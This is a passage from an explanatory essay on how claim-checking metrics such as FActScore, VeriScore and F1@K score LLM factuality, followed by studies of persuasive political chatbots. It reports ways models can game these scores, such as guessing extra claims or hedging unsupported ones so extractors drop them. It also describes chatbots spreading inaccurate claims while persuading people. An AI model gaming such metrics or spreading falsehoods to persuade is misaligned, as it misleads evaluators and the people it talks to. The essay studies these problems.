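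VeriScore instead looks for checkable claims from the start. The model reads one sentence at a time, with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace pronouns as it goes. It extracts only statements about a single event or state in the real world, and it keeps details such as times and places attached. As one would hope, it finds far more claims in biographies (about 2.1 per sentence) than in short stories (0.03).

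Some sentences are hard to divide into separate claims. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct rather than political disagreements. An extractor that breaks it into smaller claims loses the point about the precedent, but a single web search is unlikely to settle whether the whole sentence is true.

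Three annotators compared lists of claims from VeriScore and SAFE, and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of 360 judgments. To save time and money, the researchers ran SAFE without its relevance filter, which removes unwanted claims. This made the comparison somewhat unfair to SAFE, since they asked annotators to pick the list with the least uncheckable content.

VeriScore searches Google for each claim and gives the verifier up to ten results. When people checked 320 claims against such results, they judged 55% supported, 3% contradicted and 42% unsettled. The final score counts both contradicted and unsettled claims as "unsupported". This makes a low score hard to interpret, because most of the claims that fail are unsettled, and some of those are surely true.

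These methods are also slow. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues report in *VeriFastScore* that checking a single answer can take more than 100 seconds. They trained a small model to extract and verify all the claims together, using evidence from Google.

### Rewarding answers that say more

Precision doesn't measure how many claims an answer contains. In the automatic FActScore results, two small models, Alpaca and Vicuna, had similar precision, but Vicuna's biographies contained about 51 claims each and Alpaca's contained 17. Someone who wanted to learn about the person would probably prefer Vicuna's biography.

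SAFE and VeriScore both deal with this by using a measure called F1@K. Let $T$ be the number of claims in an answer, $S$ the number that have support, and $K$ the number of supported claims that the evaluator considers enough. Then

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

and the score is zero if no claim has support. $P$ is factual precision. $R$ stands for recall, though it only measures whether the answer contains enough supported claims. The formula combines the two with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low.

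With $K = 20$, an answer that makes 10 claims, 9 of them supported, has $P = 0.90$, $R = 0.45$ and a score of 0.60. An answer that makes 24 claims, 18 of them supported, has $P = 0.75$, $R = 0.90$ and a score of 0.82. The longer answer scores higher even though it has six unsupported claims and the shorter one has only one.

The choice of $K$ can decide the winner:

| Answer | Precision | F1@K with K = 10 | F1@K with K = 20 |
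|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 claims supported | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 18 of 24 claims supported | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

Real scores change just as much with $K$. *HalluLens* cites results in which GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with $K = 64$ and 66.4 with $K = 178$. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision in the same comparison, at 92.8%, but scored only 73.5 with $K = 64$ because its answers contained fewer supported claims.

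SAFE's developers based $K$ on the lengths that people prefer. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims that the tested models produced for that type of question, so adding a few long-winded models could lower the other models' scores. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses VeriScore as its main measure with GPT-5 as the checker, describes $K$ as the median number of *supported* claims, which makes $K$ smaller and scores higher.

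F1@K also rewards guessing. As long as $S$ is no greater than $K$, the formula simplifies to

$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{T + K}$$

and it follows that one more claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of having support is more than half the current score. The 10-claim answer scores 0.60, so it would benefit from any extra claim with a better than 30% chance of being right. If it added ten claims and only five of them had support, its precision would drop from 90% to 70%, but its score would rise to 0.70. This makes F1@K a slightly awkward choice for a paper called *Only Say What You Know*.

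The measure also doesn't distinguish important claims from padding. A biography of Mary I that never explains how she regained her place in the succession could still reach $K$ by listing her relatives.

### Weighting claims by the harm they could do

In some fields, treating all claims as equally important could be dangerous. If an answer gives a vet the wrong dose of a drug, getting the study's publication year right matters little. *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a model rate each claim from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct harm to the patient). The rating reflects how much harm would follow if the claim were wrong and a vet acted on it, whether or not it is wrong.

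Separately, a model decides whether the excerpts that the answer cites support the claim. If $w_i$ is the harm rating of claim $i$, and $v_i$ is 1 for a supported claim and 0 for an unsupported one, then the score for a passage is

$$1 - \frac{\sum_i w_i^{\,p}(1 - v_i)}{\sum_i w_i^{\,p}}$$

The researchers set the exponent $p$ to 2.426 so that, in a passage with equal numbers of claims at each level, the level-5 claims carry half of the total weight. One level-5 claim counts about as much as 50 level-1 claims.

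If a passage has four level-2 claims and one level-5 claim about a dose, and only one of the five lacks support, ordinary precision is 80%. The weighted score is about 30% if the unsupported claim is the one about the dose, but 92% if it is a level-2 claim.

Weighting claims by harm is sensible, but the evidence that it improves the score is mixed. Vets and veterinary students labelled 4,986 claims from answers by six models, and the researchers used these labels to calculate an expert version of each score. They then tested how well the automatic scores matched the expert ones, with and without harm ratings. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge model, the harm ratings raised the correlation from 0.67 to 0.74 for a version of the score that adds up the unsupported harm in a passage. For the version above, which gives a share between 0 and 1, the correlation with the experts' harm-weighted shares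 was 0.77 without the ratings and 0.76 with them. Kartáč and colleagues suggest that dividing by the total weight removes the information about magnitude, so the score depends mostly on the support verdicts.

Harm is also harder to judge than support. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' agreement was 0.62 on whether excerpts supported claims and 0.46 on how harmful the claims could be. The experts mostly used the middle of the harm scale, while models most often chose 4. A weighted score therefore replaces a clearly false assumption with somewhat subjective ratings, which is probably still an improvement in medicine.

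The same experiment also compared claim checking with overall ratings. When the researchers asked Gemini 3.6 Flash for a single risk-adjusted score without listing any claims, the correlation with the expert score was 0.46, compared with 0.76 for the full procedure. The gap was larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 0.33 against 0.73. Part of the advantage arises because the expert score was itself a sum over claims. The gap is still large enough to suggest that a judge model doesn't do this accounting reliably unless it lists the claims.

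VetScore is narrower than FActScore in that it tests only whether an answer matches its own citations, so an answer that accurately repeats a bad study would pass. Like FActScore, it doesn't penalize omissions.

### What OpenAI reports now

AI developers also publish claim-level figures for their own models, usually in a system card, the document of test results that accompanies a release. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), dated December 11, introduced GPT-5.2. The news site Aigazine lists these results from the card, for thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations:

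| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

At an error rate of 0.8%, about one answer in 17 still had a major error. The figures are a year old, and newer models may well do better.

These figures don't match OpenAI's earlier chart, where GPT-5 Thinking had about four times the rate of incorrect claims (4.5%) but a lower rate of answers with a major error (4.8%). The prompts, the grader or the definition of a claim must have differed, so numbers from different cards are hardly comparable. They are even less comparable with the 2023 FActScore results, which came from a test that deliberately included obscure people.

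The 2026 cards test for hallucinations differently. The hallucination sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, each have a single test, "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users". Testing on cases where users noticed a problem is a good way to check whether a new model has fixed known failures. But those cases are presumably harder than average, and they leave out errors that no user spotted.

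The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, prominently reports a score of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This appears to measure only how often the model misdescribes its own abilities, not the share of false claims in ordinary answers, since the post elsewhere says that Astra misdescribes its abilities a third as often as its predecessor. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that the Astra card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its tests.

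As models improve, the verifier's mistakes matter more. Suppose a model gets 99% of its claims right, and a verifier catches every false claim but also rejects 1% of the true ones. It would report an error rate of about 2%, twice the real figure, and about half of the claims it flagged would be correct. A comparison between two models is safer than either number alone, provided the verifier makes mistakes at the same rate for both. The rates could easily differ if one model phrases its claims in a way that the verifier is more likely to accept.

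## Whether wording still affects the verdict once claims are extracted

The two Panama Canal answers tie only if the extractor turns them into the same list of claims and the verifier judges each claim on its content alone. But the extractor may treat a confident sentence differently from a hesitant one when identifying claims, and it can add or remove certainty when rewriting them. A verifier without enough evidence may rely on how plausible a claim sounds, and a verifier given the whole answer is also exposed to the tone that extraction was supposed to remove.

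### What a good list of claims looks like

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, judge a list of claims by three criteria:

- Entailment means that if the answer is true, every extracted claim must be true too.
- Coverage means that the list includes everything checkable in the answer and leaves out the rest.
- Decontextualization means that each claim makes sense alone and keeps the meaning it had in the answer.

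They don't require claims to be as small as possible, because there is no clear point at which to stop splitting them. Even "California has implemented a ban" contains the claim that California exists.

It is hard to tell by reading an extracted claim whether it keeps enough context. Suppose an answer says that John Smith supported government regulations in a podcast about electric vehicles, and the extractor writes "John Smith supports government regulations". The claim looks complete, but a search might find that he opposes regulations in healthcare, and the verifier would then reject a claim that was true in context. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore test whether the missing context affects the verdict. A model adds to the claim all the context it can find in the answer, the system searches for evidence on both versions, and the researchers compare the results.

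Claimify, a claim extractor, works through an answer one sentence at a time. It first decides whether the sentence contains anything that can be checked, and cuts the parts that can't. For example, in a sentence about an explosion spinning a neutron star at "mind blowing speeds", it cuts that phrase but keeps the figure of up to 600 rotations per second.

Next, Claimify checks for ambiguity. For example, a sentence saying that AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at two companies could mean that each company saw both advances or only one. If readers who saw the context would probably agree on a meaning, Claimify rewrites the sentence to state that meaning. Otherwise it drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts. Dropping a sentence for ambiguity seems to be rare, since ambiguity and unusable fragments together removed 9% of sentences from one of the evaluations,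 and fragments alone made up 8%.

Finally, it splits the sentence into claims and puts any inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The instructions are written for fact-checkers who each see a single claim and nothing else, so they never encounter the answer's tone.

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with SAFE, VeriScore and DnD (a method that splits sentences and adds context in one step) on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. Human annotators had marked which sentences contained a checkable claim.

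| Method | Extracted claims that follow from the answer | Sentences with a claim that it found | Sentences without a claim that it skipped | Checkable details captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 93.9% | 88.3% | 87.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 67.8% | 97.9% | 56.1% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 99.5% | 6.5% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 99.6% | 2.7% | 92.2% |

Claimify best balances catching sentences that contain claims with skipping those that don't. VeriScore skips nearly everything that isn't a claim, but it also misses about a third of the sentences that contain one. SAFE and DnD extract something from almost every sentence, partly because their instructions don't cover sentences without claims. The same researchers designed Claimify and the tests, and GPT-4o did both the extraction and much of the grading, so the exact margins are uncertain.

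The methods differed much less on context. With Google as the search engine, adding the missing context changed the verdict for 11.5% of Claimify's claims and 12% to 13% of the other methods' claims. Some of those changes probably came from different search results rather than the added context. Still, the results suggest that an extractor's wording can change the verdict even when the extractor is fairly good.

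### Sentences that never reach the verifier

An answer's warmth can still affect its score if the extractor treats pleasantries as claims. In one list from the evaluation, a chatbot's compliment had become two claims, that the user's question was interesting and that it was important. If an extractor turned the compliment in the warm Panama Canal answer into a claim, and the verifier found no support for it, that answer would have five supported claims out of seven and score 71%, while the flat answer with the same facts would still score 83%.

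If an extractor skips too much, hedging can affect the verdict. Claimify rejected a sentence saying that a medical advance "could revolutionize transplantation" because "could" marks speculation. From another sentence, it kept the claim that logging and climate change threaten certain organisms, but cut the warning that the organisms may not survive much longer. Both decisions are defensible, since nobody can check a forecast yet. However, a hedged statement about the present can look much like a forecast, so an extractor might skip it even though it can be checked.

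Suppose an answer makes eight claims and six have support, so its precision is 75%. If the writer adds "could" to the two unsupported claims and the extractor drops them as speculation, precision rises to 100%. F1@K also rises, because the answer has the same number of supported claims out of a smaller total. The reader still gets the same two unsupported ideas, in a slightly weaker form.

People also find it hard to say what counts as a claim. The annotators' agreement in their first practice round was only 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It reached 0.72 in the final round, after they had discussed their disagreements.

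### Opinions and reported statements

Extractors also need rules for opinions and for statements attributed to someone else. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) sets these out in detail. Its extractor leaves out opinions that have no source and records a sourced opinion as the claim that the person expressed it. If a sentence says that an "innovative" company released a product, the extractor records only the release. When a sentence uses a verb such as "said", "found" or "estimates", the extractor treats the act of reporting as the main claim. It keeps words such as "may" and "can".

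Claimify also keeps attributions. If John highlights the importance of clear communication, the claim must be that John highlights it, not that clear communication is important.

These rules preserve what the answer asserts, but they change what the verifier has to check. "Some historians say that the canal changed hands in 1989" is true if some historians say this, so an answer could repeat a falsehood and still score well by attributing it to someone. But removing the attribution would make an accurate report of someone else's mistake count as an error.

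Metropolitansky and Larson instruct the grader of extracted claims to ignore attributions to undefined sources, such as "based on the search results", but to keep the others. The grader would probably still keep "some historians", since Claimify's own examples keep phrases like "some experts".

TriQua also stores the core of a claim separately from details such as its date and place. In the claim that France had 64.5 million people in 2026, excluding overseas departments, the population figure is one unit, and the year and the exclusion are two more. If only the year is wrong, one of the three units fails, whereas in VeriScore the entire claim would fail.

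On 157 ChatGPT biographies, TriQua's scores differed from scores based on human labels by an average of about 8 percentage points, compared with about 9 for VeriScore, so the practical gain was small. A hedge isn't extracted as a separate unit, because "may" stays inside the core claim.

In *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026), a model splits each sentence into claims, and a program then checks that each claim makes only one assertion, that the names, dates and numbers survive, and that no claim repeats another. On news-style sentences, the smallest model preserved only 82% of the names, dates and numbers on average before any repair.

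None of the three checks would detect a missing "may". CREDENCE has a separate measure called modality consistency, one version of which uses a list of 27 verbs. Scores on this measure ranged from 0.95 to 0.97, but it doesn't trigger repairs.

Reasoning can disappear in the same way. Tran and colleagues give the example "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline", which splits into one claim about the crash and another about the website. This split passes the checks that each claim makes a single assertion and that details are preserved, although it leaves out that the crash caused the outage.

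Rewriting can also hide an error, as with the wrong date in the canal answer. *DecMetrics* gives a similar example with a birth date.

### What a hedge does to a claim

Suppose one answer says "The drug reduces relapse" and another says "The drug may reduce relapse". The two claims need different evidence:

| Evidence | "The drug reduces relapse" | "The drug may reduce relapse" |
|---|---|---|
| Several large trials found fewer relapses | Supported | Supported, though too cautious |
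| One small trial found slightly fewer relapses | Not supported | Supported |
| No trials exist | Not supported | Depends on the verifier |
| Several large trials found no difference | Contradicted | Should fail, but a lenient verifier might accept it |

An extractor that deletes "may" from a claim changes its substance. Suppose one answer says a treatment may work, another says it works, and the only evidence is one small trial. The first answer then fails because of a claim it didn't make, and it gets the same verdict as the second.

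Keeping "may" in an extracted claim is more faithful to the answer, but then almost any evidence short of a clear negative result will support the claim. A model could therefore hedge everything and rarely be wrong while telling the reader very little.

One way around this is to treat each wording as a probability. Let $q$ be the probability that the wording conveys, and let $o$ be 1 if the drug works and 0 if it doesn't. A standard penalty, the Brier score, is

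$$(q - o)^2$$

If "reduces" conveys a 95% chance that the drug works and "may reduce" conveys a 40% chance, the confident wording has a penalty of 0.0025 if the drug works and 0.9025 if it doesn't. The hedged wording has penalties of 0.36 and 0.16. The confident wording has the lower average penalty only if the evidence is strong enough to put the chance that the drug works above 67.5%, the midpoint of 40% and 95%.

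It is hard to agree on what probability a word like "may" conveys. In the claim that a drug may work, it could suggest a 10% chance to one reader and 50% to another, and it could also mean that the drug works for some patients but not others.

Stated certainty therefore belongs to both manner and substance. No extraction rule can remove a hedge's effect on tone and leave the meaning intact.

### Rewording claims while the evidence stays the same

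The best evidence on whether verifiers respond to wording comes from an experiment in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, October 2026). The experiment used 788 claims from scientific papers, each with a figure or table that supported it and an altered version that refuted it. The verifiers were 11 open-weight vision-language models, which anyone can download and which can read both images and text.

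The researchers changed the wording in two ways. In "natural rewriting", a language model reworded each claim to correct its grammar, make it more fluent, match the style of an academic conference, impress reviewers, or sound more cautious. In "controlled injection", the model added a single cautious word, such as "approximately" or "seemingly", or a single decorative word, such as "noteworthy", and changed nothing else.

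Each verifier judged each claim ten times, and the share of "supported" verdicts served as its probability of support.

Rewording barely changed accuracy. On a strict measure, which requires the right verdict for both versions of the evidence, accuracy changed significantly in only 5 of the 77 combinations of model and rewording, and one of those changes was an improvement. The largest drop was for InternVL3-8B, from 21% to 14% under cautious rewriting. Even with the original wording, the best model got both verdicts right for only 62% of claims.

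The probabilities did change. Cautious rewriting made all 11 models more likely to say "supported", whether the evidence supported the claim or refuted it. These are the results for four of the models when the evidence refuted the original claim:

| Model | Probability of "supported", original wording | After cautious rewriting | After adding one cautious word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 31.5% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
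| InternVL3-38B | 52.0% | 61.0% | 54.7% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 53.1% | 55.5% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 19.8% | 25.9% | 21.7% |

Persuasive rewriting had the opposite effect, lowering the probability of a "supported" verdict in all 11 models when the evidence supported the claim. The drop was significant in 6 of them. So confident wording made these verifiers stricter, whereas it made the human raters in the assertiveness experiment miss errors. Corrections to grammar, fluency and academic style usually had little effect.

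Accuracy stayed stable because most models gave nearly the same verdict in all ten runs, and a shift of a few percentage points in probability rarely moves such a model across 50%. Wu and colleagues suggest that wording could matter considerably more for difficult claims, where the probability starts near 50%.

Individual verdicts also changed even where the averages stayed stable. Cautious rewriting flipped 4% to 16% of them, depending on the model and the evidence. In one case, Qwen3-VL-8B rejected a correct claim in all ten runs, then accepted it in nine out of ten after a rewrite that changed "indicated" to "suggested" and reworded a few other phrases. But correcting the grammar also flipped 3% to 12% of verdicts, so many of these flips were probably random variation or a response to any change in the text.

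A model may be right to accept cautious claims more readily. The rewriting instructions prohibited factual changes, but "approximately 46.6%" is true of more possible tables than "46.6%". Wu and colleagues therefore excluded rewrites that put a hedge right before a number or comparison. For the one model they checked this way, the shift on refuting evidence barely changed, from 4.5 points to 4.4.

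Members of the research team then checked a sample of the remaining cautious rewrites and judged that 78% kept the original meaning. The other 22% could still explain the entire effect if each raised the probability of support by about 20 points and the rest made no difference. So the experiment can't rule out that the verifiers were responding sensibly to weaker claims.

The annotators' guidelines show how hard it is to separate tone from meaning. The test was whether any possible evidence could support one version of a claim and not the other. By that test, adding "approximately" to "20% better" changes the meaning. But the guidelines treat a change from "consistently outperforms" to "arguably outperforms" as a shift in tone. This seems wrong, since a table with mixed results could contradict "consistently". The annotators also disagreed about how often meaning changed, with one seeing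 a change in about 5% of rewrites and another in 33%.

The results may not extend to every kind of claim checking, because the models had at most 38 billion parameters and the evidence consisted entirely of scientific figures and tables. Larger proprietary models that check ordinary text against web pages might be more or less sensitive to wording. The experiment also started from individual claims, so it didn't test how an answer's tone affects extraction.

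### Too little evidence, or too much of the answer

Wu and colleagues always gave the verifier the relevant figure or table. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) found in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* that style can badly mislead models judging whole news articles without evidence. The two tasks also differ in text length, so comparing them can't show whether length or evidence matters more. Evidence probably explains much of the difference, because a model without it can rely only on its memory and the wording. A verifier that can return "not enough evidence" is probably safer than one that must choose between true and false.

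In some systems, such as VeriFastScore, the model that gives the verdicts also reads the original answer. A general impression of the answer could then influence the verdict on each claim, as it seemed to do with human raters.

Hiding the answer also has a drawback, because the verifier then depends on the extractor for context. Splitting claims can introduce errors too. When Liu and colleagues tested TriQua on short claims with the evidence supplied, verifiers did better by judging each claim whole. Whole claims scored 86.2% against 85.9% for split claims with one model, and 87.6% against 83.5% with a smaller one. One reason is that a single rejected part makes the whole claim fail. The result is only weak support for showing verifiers the full answer, because the test claims lacked the compliments and apologies that chatbot answers can contain.

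The evidence gathered so far doesn't include the most direct test of claim checking. Researchers would take answers with identical facts, randomly give each one a confident, hesitant, warm or flat tone, and have both people and models judge the whole answers and the extracted claims. If the method works as intended, tone should affect the overall ratings but not the claim verdicts.

A test of whether wording still affects the verdict would need several extractions of each answer, because an extractor doesn't always produce the same list of claims twice. It would also have to vary hedges separately from other features of tone, because a hedge can change what an answer asserts, and the verdicts could differ for that reason alone.

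## Claims made in persuasive political conversations

Claim checking scores what an answer says without measuring how people react to it. To find out whether the claims themselves sway people, researchers have to measure both claims and reactions in the same conversations. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, using three experiments with UK adults. Each participant discussed a political issue with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular position.

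The experiments covered 19 language models and 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, had a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in points on that scale. The headline figure of 76,977 participants represents 42,357 different people, some of whom were counted more than once because they joined more than one experiment.

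The researchers randomly assigned the model and one of eight instructions on how to persuade. The basic instruction was just to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or supply plenty of facts and evidence (the "information prompt").

### Counting and scoring the claims

GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the 668,823 chatbot messages, so at least 30% of the messages contained none. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100. The average rating was 77, and 81% of the claims were rated above 50, the threshold for counting as accurate.

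A threshold of 50 is lenient, because a claim that is barely more right than wrong counts the same as one that is entirely right. But Hackenburg and colleagues found essentially the same patterns when they used the full scale.

To validate the procedure, two professional fact-checkers checked 198 of the messages. Their results correlated with the model's at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy. This is good agreement, but it's weaker evidence than it looks. A correlation measures how similarly two raters order the messages, so it would be just as high if the model rated everything 10 points too generously. The researchers also chose messages spread evenly from few claims to many and from inaccurate to accurate, which tends to produce a higher correlation than a random sample would. All 198 messages came from a single version of GPT-4o.

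The absolute accuracy figures are less stable than the correlations suggest. With the information prompt, 56% of GPT-4.5's claims were accurate in the second experiment and 72% in the third, although both experiments used the same set of issues. Accuracy for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o rose from 73% to 84%. It's unclear why the figures changed, so comparisons within one experiment are safer than comparisons between experiments.

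A conversation without any claims has no accuracy score, so the accuracy figures exclude it. The sample sizes for the third experiment imply that this removed only 0.3% of conversations under the information prompt, but about 26% under the other seven prompts. The accuracy comparison is therefore not quite between randomly assigned groups. The figures are also averages over conversations, so a conversation with one claim counts as much as one with 40.

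### The effect of asking for facts

The information prompt was the most persuasive of the eight overall. It moved people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction. Since the assignment was random, the instruction itself must have caused the difference, apart from chance. These are the results for all eight instructions in the third experiment:

| Instruction to the model | Claims per conversation | Persuasion compared with the basic instruction |
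|---|---|---|
| Supply facts and evidence | 21.8 | +2.8 |
| Argue as in a parliamentary debate | 12.8 | +1.2 |
| Use any of the other strategies | 12.4 | +1.9 |
| Show that other people agree | 12.0 | −0.9 |
| Tell stories | 6.9 | −0.8 |
| Be as persuasive as possible (basic) | 4.3 | 0 |
| Draw out the person's own views first | 2.4 | −3.5 |
| Appeal to the person's moral values | 2.1 | −1.8 |

The information prompt also made the claims less accurate. The table below is from the same experiment. The first number in each pair is for the other seven instructions combined, and the second is for the information prompt.

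| Model | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

The excluded conversations probably can't explain drops this large. If the information prompt had no real effect on the accuracy of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the extra 26% of conversations that the prompt brought into the average would need an accuracy of about 16% to lower the average from 78% to 62%.

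The percentages understate how many false claims people saw. Multiplying the averages for the March 2025 version gives a rough count of 2 inaccurate claims per conversation under the other instructions and more than 10 under the information prompt. Accurate claims also rose, from about 7 to 17.

Two other changes raised persuasion and lowered accuracy. In one, a separate model chose the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. For two open-weight Llama models, this added 2.3 points of persuasion and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The other was OpenAI's update to GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. Neither group of participants was more likely to include any particular kind of person, so the gap is a real difference between the versions,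 but nobody outside OpenAI knows which part of the update produced it.

The abstract's claim that the methods that increased persuasion "systematically decreased factual accuracy" is a little too strong. When the researchers gave open-weight models of different sizes the same conversational training, the larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate. Choosing among candidate replies also made the commercial models in the third experiment slightly more persuasive (by 0.8 points) with no detectable loss of accuracy. The trade-off is common in these experiments, but it seems avoidable.

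The researchers used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive. These had an average persuasive effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conversations. They also contained more claims (22.5 on average, compared with 5.6), and a larger share of those claims were inaccurate (30%, compared with 16%).

### Whether the number of claims is the cause

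The information prompt increased both persuasion and the number of claims, but this doesn't show that the claims caused the persuasion. An instruction to supply evidence could also make replies longer or better organised, or leave less room for questions.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points of extra persuasion. They compared the average number of claims under each instruction with the average final opinion. This is better than comparing individual conversations, because a participant who was already interested might have talked for longer and so received more claims. But the result is still a correlation, because the researchers randomised the instructions and not the number of claims. The correlation was 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99, so its strength is very uncertain.

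The figure of 0.30 also hides a lot of variation. Dividing the information prompt's extra persuasion by its extra claims gives a different answer in each set of conversations:

| Conversations | Extra claims | Extra persuasion (points) | Points per extra claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, first conversation | 6.5 | 1.4 | 0.22 |
| First experiment, second conversation | 6.4 | 2.7 | 0.41 |
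| Second experiment | 5.7 | 2.1 | 0.36 |
| Third experiment | 17.5 | 2.8 | 0.16 |

The return per added claim was lowest in the third experiment, where the prompt added by far the most claims. This is consistent with later claims having less effect than earlier ones, though the experiments also used different models.

The number of claims doesn't explain some of the results. In the third experiment, telling people that others agreed involved almost three times as many claims as the basic instruction but was slightly less persuasive. Grok-3 made the most claims of any model in that experiment but was less persuasive than GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o. Its low accuracy may have put people off, or its arguments may have been poor.

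The researchers tested whether false claims increased persuasion by telling Llama-3.1-405B to use made-up information. Persuasion fell by 0.7 points, a change well within chance. However, the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points, so the test was unlikely to detect an effect. In the correlational data, conditions with more inaccurate claims also weren't reliably more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. The best guess is that inaccuracy was mostly a side effect of producing so many claims.

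The claim counter may also have been responding to style, as extractors sometimes do. To check this, the researchers repeated the analysis with participants' own ratings of how much they had learned, and got much the same result. A counting error therefore can't be the whole explanation. But the ratings can't fully separate being informed from feeling informed, since someone who has just changed their mind may well say they learned a lot.

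### AI against expert human persuaders

A follow-up released in June 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), came closer to varying the amount of information directly. It compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders. These included crowd workers, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. For the political issues, all the models had an information prompt. The AI was more persuasive than every group of humans.

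The AI also wrote much more than the debaters, and faster. The researchers therefore added a constrained version whose messages were set to match the debaters' in length and delay. Some of the debaters returned after about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Claims per conversation | Persuasion compared with unconstrained AI |
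|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | about 3 | −6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | about 5 | −4.1 |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 | about 12 | −4.2 |
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | 0 |

The claim counts for the debaters are estimates, based on the finding that coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54%.

Participants were randomly assigned to the constrained or unconstrained AI, so the limits on length and speed caused the reduction of about 4.2 points in the AI's effect (interval 2.8 to 5.5). This is the strongest evidence in either study that the amount an AI can say matters. But the limits changed several things at once. They cut the number of claims by two thirds and the number of words by about four fifths, and they gave people a minute and a half between messages to think of objections. Participants also felt less understood by the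 constrained AI and enjoyed the conversation less, although their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell further.

Hackenburg and colleagues examined correlations across 13 groups of conversations. The logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. On a logarithmic scale, going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. When they included both the number of words and the number of claims in the same model, claims had the stronger association with persuasion.

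They then estimated how much of the AI's advantage over humans would remain if both had made the same number of claims. When they excluded the constrained AI, the estimate was 0.9 points in the AI's favour, with an interval from −1.1 to 3.0. When they included it, the estimate was 1.4 points in the humans' favour, with an interval from −0.1 to 3.0. Neither estimate is clearly different from zero, so the number of claims can statistically account for much of the advantage, and possibly all of it. Other factors may also matter, since the first interval includes an AI advantage of up to 3 points.

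The sign changes because the coached debaters persuaded people exactly as well as the constrained AI did, with fewer than half as many claims. Either their claims were better chosen, or they did something useful that the number of claims doesn't measure. This seems to be a problem for the idea that persuasion depends only on the number of claims.

Confident wording doesn't explain the AI's advantage either. The AI used fewer emphatic words, such as "absolutely" and "very", than the humans did, and also fewer hedges. Adjusting for these differences didn't reduce its lead. At least in this setting, the volume of information predicted persuasion better than these markers of tone.

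In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants from the political experiments again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. It's uncertain how far the link between claims and persuasion extends beyond opinions to actions. In a separate experiment, an AI that used concrete facts about a charity's impact raised more money than professional canvassers did, but the researchers cite earlier work in which information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action.

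### Volume as well as precision

As with the biographies, factual precision doesn't measure how many claims a chatbot makes. Suppose one chatbot makes 5 claims about a policy and 4 are accurate, while another makes 40 and 32 are accurate. Both score 80%. The second chatbot would probably persuade more people, and it would leave them with eight false claims instead of one.

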